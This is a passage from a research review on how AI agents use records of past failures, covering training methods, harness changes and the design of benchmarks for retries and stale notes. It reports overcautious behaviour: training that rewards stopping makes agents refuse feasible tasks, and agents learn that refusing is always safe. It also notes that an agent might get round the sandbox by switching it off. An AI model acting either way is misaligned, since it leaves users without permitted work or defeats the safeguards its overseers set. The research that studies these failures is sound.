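The gain came from distinguishing between tasks. Before training, when Hathidara had the model always pick its most likely token, it gave exactly 50% at the first step on all 64 tasks in a small test. After training, it recognised many hard tasks from the start, but it was no better at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task.

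The one exception was TextWorld, a set of text games, where training helped the agent tell attempts apart. AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt.

An agent with a failure record mainly needs to tell attempts apart. An install tried at 10:02 and again at 10:32 is the same task under different circumstances. Hathidara's agent also had no record of its earlier attempts, so this training couldn't teach it how much to lower its forecast after a failure. The training could be extended by putting the record of a failed attempt in the prompt and grading the agent's forecast for the next attempt.

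### Rewarding success across several attempts

A second approach trains the agent to use its failures. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a failed attempt earns no reward, even if it reveals what the agent needs to know. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LaMer, which treats up to three attempts at the same task as a single unit for training. After each failure, the agent writes a reflection and starts again with its history in the prompt.

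The training gives earlier attempts part of the reward from later ones. If the first attempt fails and the second succeeds, the actions in the first attempt receive 60% of the second attempt's reward. If only the third succeeds, they receive 36% of the third attempt's reward. The training also rewards each reflection according to how well the next attempt goes.

The table compares LaMer with the best conventional training method in the study, using the small model Qwen3-4B.

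| Environment | Conventional, first attempt | Conventional, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

LaMer did worse than the conventionally trained agent on the first attempt in two of the three environments, but it recovered from failure far more often. After failing once at MineSweeper, it succeeded on the second attempt about 40% of the time, compared with 6% for the conventionally trained agent. On two kinds of household task left out of training, LaMer succeeded 81% and 50% of the time, compared with 58% and 36%.

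The reflections accounted for much of the gain. An agent that kept only its reflections solved 56% of the Sokoban puzzles within three attempts, compared with 35% for one that kept only its transcripts. In Ye and colleagues' study of software repair, lessons written by an untrained model did no better than transcripts. The tasks and models were very different, but the contrast suggests an agent can learn to write more useful lessons. LaMer took about twice as long to train, because the attempts at each task have to run one after another.

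*Meta-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar kind of improvement without changing the model's weights. One model acts, and a second rewrites the first model's instructions after each attempt. The system optimises the second model's written guidance by proposing changes based on a series of attempts and keeping only those that improve results on a separate set of tasks.

On text adventure games, the optimised guidance raised the score from 0.22 to 0.40, on a measure that gives later attempts more weight. On games left out of the optimisation, the score rose from 0.29 to 0.41. The optimisation cost $30–70 per benchmark. People can also read the guidance, which they can't do with trained weights. It tells the second model to work out whether a failure came from bad advice or from the agent ignoring good advice, and to recommend useful discoveries "only under the source conditions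 where they succeeded".

Neither method requires the agent to give a probability. Both restart every attempt from the same initial state, so a correct lesson from the first attempt remains correct in the third. An agent can therefore do well in training by trusting its record completely, without considering whether a note is out of date.

### Rewarding what the agent writes down

Training can also target the memory itself. If a faulty note causes a failure ten sessions later, a reward for the final outcome does little to identify that note. *TrustMem* (Yang, Paul and colleagues, 2026) therefore graded every change to the memory as the agent made it.

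Their agent, also based on Qwen3-4B, read a long text in pieces and could add, revise or delete notes after each piece. A second model checked whether each update covered the important information, kept valid older notes and added only claims supported by the text or the existing memory. The agent produced several possible updates from the same starting point, and the training favoured the update that the second model rated highest over the one it rated lowest.

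| Error | Share of TrustMem's updates | Reduction from the best other system |
|---|---|---|
| Left out important information | 8.08% | 40% |
| Distorted existing information | 0.14% | 79% |
| Added an unsupported claim | 0.01% | 50% |

The last reduction is from about 0.02% to 0.01%, so most of the practical benefit came from leaving out less. Better notes also helped with later tasks. The average score on the validation tasks fell from 66.3 to 58.7 when Yang and colleagues removed the checker's grade from the reward.

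The training texts were documents, conversations and labelled examples, not records of failed actions. A checker of this kind could teach an agent to write "the request timed out" instead of "no network access here". But the checker is a language model too and might accept the agent's hasty diagnosis. It also can't detect a change that nobody reported, so the training would reward the agent for keeping a note that is no longer true.

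### What the training environments must contain

These methods train different skills. An agent could in principle learn all of them, but only for the situations in its training. The table lists the habit that each omission from the training would probably teach. Its entries are inferences from the evidence, not experimental results.

| What the training leaves out | Habit it would teach | Reason |
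|---|---|---|
| Faults that last | Always retry | Every retry works in the end |
| Faults that clear | Never retry | Repeating an action never helps |
| Faults that need time to clear | Retry at once | Waiting has no benefit |
| Stale or mistaken records | Obey every note | Checking a note never changes the best action |
| True records | Ignore every note | Following a note never helps |
| A price on checking | Check before every action | A check can only help |
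| A loss from giving up | Decline anything doubtful | Refusing is always safe |

There is some direct evidence that optimizing an agent for one kind of case can make it worse at the opposite kind. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for a harness that would make an agent stop when a task was impossible. When they rewarded only correct stopping, the agent's success on new, possible customer-service tasks fell from 59% to 28%, and it got no better at stopping on new impossible ones. When a separate search also rewarded completing possible tasks, success on those stayed at 59%. Each figure comes from a single run of 32 tasks, and the search changed the harness rather than the model, but training a model with the same reward would create the same incentive. In their study of wrong drafts, Cheng and colleagues similarly found that a model trained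 to start afresh after a bad draft became worse at using good ones.

The proportion of faults that clear during training also matters. Hathidara's agent learned how often it succeeded in training, and an agent trained on faults would probably learn how often they clear. If 90% cleared in training but only 30% do in use, an agent that kept saying 90% would have an average Brier score of 0.57, compared with 0.21 if it said 30%. The designers should therefore vary the proportion from one environment to the next and give the agent enough evidence to estimate it.

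In a hypothetical training version of the install example, the environment starts by secretly picking a cause for the timeout and, if the cause is an outage, when it will end. It also gives the agent notes from an earlier session, some of them true, some out of date and some wrong from the start. Reading the sandbox settings takes ten seconds, drawing the chart by hand takes twenty minutes, and the agent has to state a probability before it decides whether to try the install.

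The environment should grade that forecast even if the agent decides not to try. Otherwise the agent could avoid bad grades by not trying, and the hot stove effect would bias the training data. A simulated environment can easily check whether the install would have worked by running it in a hidden copy. Barkan and colleagues could grade forecasts for declined offers in a similar way, because they had separately tested the models on the same tasks.

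### The case for changing the harness instead

Developers could improve the harness instead of training the model. A harness can already block repeated commands and schedule retries, and it can calculate the chance that an outage has ended, which a model would have to estimate. Changes to a harness are easier to inspect and reverse than changes to a model's weights. They may also carry over to the next model, whereas a model's trained forecasts of its own success could go out of date as soon as the model improves.

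The model may already have much of the knowledge it needs. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 84% of impossible command-line tasks but stopped properly, for the right reason, in only 41%. In a separate search, changing only the harness raised the rate of proper stops from 45% to 94%, but this was measured on the same tasks the search had used. On new customer-service tasks, the agent stopped properly in 10 of 32 cases with the better of the two harnesses, compared with 8 with the harness that the other search had started from.

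A harness can correct overconfidence too, by adjusting every forecast according to how past forecasts turned out. Kaddour and colleagues reduced GPT-5.2 Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01 this way. But the adjustment keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it can't help a model that gives good and bad attempts nearly the same probability. GPT-5.2 Codex had an AUROC of only 0.58, and its corrected forecasts were probably all close to its success rate of 35%.

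It therefore makes sense to start with the harness for anything it can calculate or look up, such as when a server has probably recovered from an outage or whether a file has changed. Training is more promising for judgements that can't be settled from logs, such as whether an agent that has failed a test five times is one edit away from a fix or working on the wrong file.

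## How can beliefs about past failures be tested?

After training the model or changing the harness, developers need to test whether the agent handles its failure records better. A good test counts repeated failures and also includes cases where the agent should try again. Without those cases, an agent could get a perfect score by never retrying anything that failed.

### The same record in two worlds

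Suppose an agent needs to install a plotting library and starts a session at 2 p.m. with this note: "10:02, the sandbox refused the connection to the package server." In one version of the test, the sandbox still blocks the network. In the other, the user lifted the block at noon. The note is the same in both versions, so any fixed rule about retrying after a failure gives the wrong answer in one of them.

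Each version comes with and without a visible cue. The cue is the latest line of a complete log of changes to the sandbox settings, shown in the prompt. It reads "12:00, outgoing traffic allowed" if the block has been lifted and "12:00, time zone changed" if it remains. Both versions show a line because otherwise an agent could pass by retrying whenever it saw one. Without the cue, the two versions look identical until the agent tries the install or reads the settings.

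The test produces four scores:

- **Repeated failures:** the agent tries the install while the block is in place.
- **Missed opportunities:** the agent goes without the library although the install would have worked.
- **Checks:** the agent reads the settings before deciding.
- **Stated probabilities:** before any check, the agent states the chance that the install would work now, and the Brier score grades the answer.

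The table shows how four simple agents would do on 100 cases, with 25 for each combination of world and cue.

| Agent | Repeated failures | Missed opportunities | Checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always retries, states 100% | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Never retries, states 0% | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always checks, states 50% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.25 |
| Follows the cue, and checks only without one | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.125 |

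The last agent states 100% or 0% when it sees the cue and 50% when it doesn't, which is the best it can do. The designer should vary the share of blocks that have gone, as in training. The designer also shouldn't add the scores without weighting each by the harm involved, because a second payment can do far more harm than a second failed install.

The effect of a cue depends on its wording and position. When Xu and colleagues told agents that a service had changed since they last used it, success rose only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation raised success to 99% when placed beside the request, but lowered it to 29% when placed in the system prompt. A test should therefore include several cues.

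### An experiment that varied both the record and the world

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in AppWorld, the simulated set of apps. They paused an agent just after it had changed an app's data, for example by sending an email. They set the app's reply in the transcript to say that the action had either succeeded or failed, and separately set the database to its state before or after the change. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from each of the four combinations. The table shows how often they completed the whole task, over 65 tasks.

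| Reply in the transcript | Change missing from the database | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

A failure record helped by 17 points in the first world and did harm in the second, so a study of only one world would have missed one of these effects. False failure records also led to duplicates. On tasks that involved adding a new entry, Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success.

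Part of the effect may come from the wording, since the failure message included a statement that no data had changed, while the success message was the app's normal reply. By a strict statistical standard, the general pattern held for six of the eight models tested. The clearest exception was GPT-4o-mini, an older model that repeated the request in more than half of its runs regardless of the record.

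### Benchmarks that reward only avoidance

Two benchmarks test memory of failures but don't include cases where the failed action would now work. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,821 recorded runs on six kinds of task, from text adventures to travel planning, with the mistakes labelled. In one part, a model has to identify whether a run contains a failure, where it happened and why. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1, both from 2025, got all three right for fewer than 30% of runs.

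The other part tests whether an agent learns from the mistake. The agent first processes a recorded run that contains a mistake, such as walking back and forth between two rooms, followed by up to nine runs without that kind of mistake. It then takes over another run just before a similar mistake would occur, so that it has a chance to repeat it. The *failure avoidance rate* is the share of cases in which the agent avoids the mistake. For errors made in a single step, this rate was 49% when the model had diagnosed the earlier failure correctly and 37% otherwise.

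A high avoidance rate doesn't mean an agent does well. On BabyAI, a set of navigation puzzles, the memory system with the highest rate (40.5%) won 8.9% of games, while the one with the lowest (14.6%) won 33.5%. Walking in circles is nearly always a mistake, so it makes sense to reward agents for avoiding it. But the benchmark can't show whether an agent would keep avoiding a package server that had recovered.

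*EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong et al., 2026) tested agents in simulated homes. In 263 of the 2,554 cases, the agent's history includes a failed action that reveals something it couldn't see. For example, if the agent has found that the top drawer is locked, it should choose the bottom one when it later needs a drawer. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded in 60.5% of these cases. The benchmark also measures how often agents repeat known errors. Gemini repeated them slightly more often than InternVL3-8B (14.1% against 10.3%), although InternVL3-8B succeeded in only 5.3% of cases.

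The locked drawer stays locked for the rest of the test. In a separate group of 1,052 cases, someone moves an object or changes its state, and the agent has to act on the latest information. With GPT-5.4-mini, a memory system called TeleMem succeeded in 72% of these cases but only 4.2% of those about failed actions. Neither score measures whether an agent can notice that someone has unlocked the drawer.

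### Benchmarks that mix temporary and lasting faults

Other benchmarks do include failures that a retry would fix. In an example from *When Tools Fail* (2026), a date-conversion tool returns an error on the first call. One model tries again and finishes the task, while another abandons the tool and leaves the remaining steps undone. *Bench2Robust* (2026) distinguishes between errors that a retry can fix, errors that require another tool, and errors that nothing will fix. These benchmarks test how an agent responds to a new error, which is easier than judging an old note because the agent can often just try again.

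*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names, so the agents had to find out by experiment what each one did. In some versions, valid calls timed out at random. In others, some tools swapped names between tasks, so the agent's earlier knowledge went out of date. Without memory, the 15 models tested completed an average of 32% of five-task sessions when neither happened, 26% with timeouts, 23% with swaps, and only 3% with timeouts, swaps and time-limited tasks combined. But timeouts don't count towards the limit on actions, so the benchmark doesn't penalise an agent for retrying too often after one.

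### Controls

A test of failure records needs to compare them with plain retries, because retrying alone fixed about 30% of the failures in Ye and colleagues' study of Python bugs. Starting some runs without a note also shows whether the note helps. In Xu and colleagues' tests with incomplete documentation, valid experience raised success from 63% to 100%.

Another control is to tell the agent only that its last attempt failed, as Ye and colleagues also did. This message should match the record in length and position, because even a note with no useful information can affect the result. In AppWorld, a neutral note of this kind raised Sonnet 5's success rate by 6.7 points.

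The test should use both records the designer wrote and records the agent made itself. Written records let the designer give every agent the same failure, but they can teach the agent good habits. After a silent change to a service, Xu and colleagues' agents succeeded 46% of the time when they had done the earlier task themselves and 88% when the researchers had written the record of it. The written record included a step that checked the stored result, and the agents copied that step. When the record lacked that step, they succeeded 58% of the time. These were records of successes, but a written failure record could have the same effect if it shows an agent calmly looking for the cause.

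The designer also needs to check for side effects, as Ye and colleagues did by running each project's full test suite. In the install test, an agent might install the library by switching off the sandbox, so the designer should inspect the settings after each run.

Small details of the prompt can matter as much as the record. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid idempotency key and one that it shouldn't use. It chose the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the other was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the other was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other models retried less often when the retry came first in the list of options. A test should therefore vary the prompt's wording and the order of the options.

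The harness can affect the results too. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), Google's agent toolkit has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model guidance. A test run with such a plugin on measures the effects of the plugin as well as the model's own behavior.

### How many cases a test needs

Retries of the same failure aren't independent, and Ye and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.40 between them. If each failure gets *m* retries and the correlation is ρ, those retries say as much about the overall success rate as this many independent ones:

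m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Five retries are therefore worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.40), or about 1.9, independent retries. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.40, or 2.5, so adding new failures is usually better than adding more retries. The 0.40 comes from retries that received different records, but the type of record explained less than 1% of the variation, so identical retries would probably give a similar figure.

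Suppose a designer expects the visible cue to reduce missed opportunities from 40% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, with different failures in each condition, the number of failures per condition is

7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² ≈ 353

The designer can reduce this by running the same failures with and without the cue, so that differences in difficulty largely cancel out. If the correlation between the two runs is also 0.40, about 212 failures are enough. Each failure has to run four times, with and without the cue in each of the two worlds, which makes 848 runs. Detecting a drop from 40% to 20% would take only about 48 failures, or 192 runs.

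Ye and colleagues reached a similar estimate from their own data. They calculated that detecting a 10-point gain would take 52 to 103 bugs that the agent sometimes fails to fix. At their average of 3.5 failures per bug, that is about 180 to 360 failures. Testing stronger agents takes a larger pool of tasks, because they fail less often. In 450 first attempts at the same bugs, GPT-5.4-mini failed 181 times and GPT-5.4 failed 85 times.

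### What existing tests leave out

The table compares tests that bear on failure records. It lists the most important omission for each one.

| Test | What it varies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nakayashiki's discount ban | Whether the ban still holds, whether dates hint at a change, and how many records the agent may check | Stated probabilities, and failures by the agent itself |
| Pakhomov and colleagues | Whether the record reports success or failure, and whether the change took effect | Stated probabilities |
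| Xu and colleagues | Whether earlier experience is valid, outdated or absent | Records of failures |
| STALE | Whether new evidence replaces an old fact or undermines it indirectly | Failed attempts |
| Wang and colleagues' StateChangeBench | How many steps separate a change from the beliefs it affects | Failed attempts |
| MemTrapBench | How the system stores a misleading history | Retries |
| ImpasseBench, by Chen and colleagues | Whether a fault is lasting or temporary | Notes from earlier sessions |
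| *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* | Whether an error can clear on a retry | Faults that need time to clear |
| RetryBench, by Liu and colleagues | What happened to a request that timed out | Notes from earlier sessions |
| Toh and colleagues | Random timeouts and swapped tool names | A penalty for retrying after a timeout |
| Xie and colleagues, Ye and colleagues and *LongPuzzleBench* | How much of a failed attempt the agent keeps | Obstacles that disappear |
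| Huang and colleagues | How similar the earlier failure is, and how many runs ago it happened | Failed actions that would now work |
| Liang and colleagues | What the agent has to remember | Failed actions that would now work |

None of these tests gives an agent a record of its own failure in two matched worlds, varies whether the agent sees a cue, and asks it for a probability. Nakayashiki's test comes closest. Its designer could get the missing probability by asking the agent, before it chooses its checks, how likely it is that the ban still holds. That question might prompt the agent to check the ban, so some runs should leave the question out.

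Using the agent's own failures takes more work, because agents fail in different ways and sometimes don't fail at all. Xu and colleagues needed successes instead, so they repeated each earlier task up to ten times until the agent succeeded. For the install test, the designer could run the first session with the block in place and keep the runs in which the agent fails and writes a note. Each note would then go into two copies of the second session, one with the block and one without.
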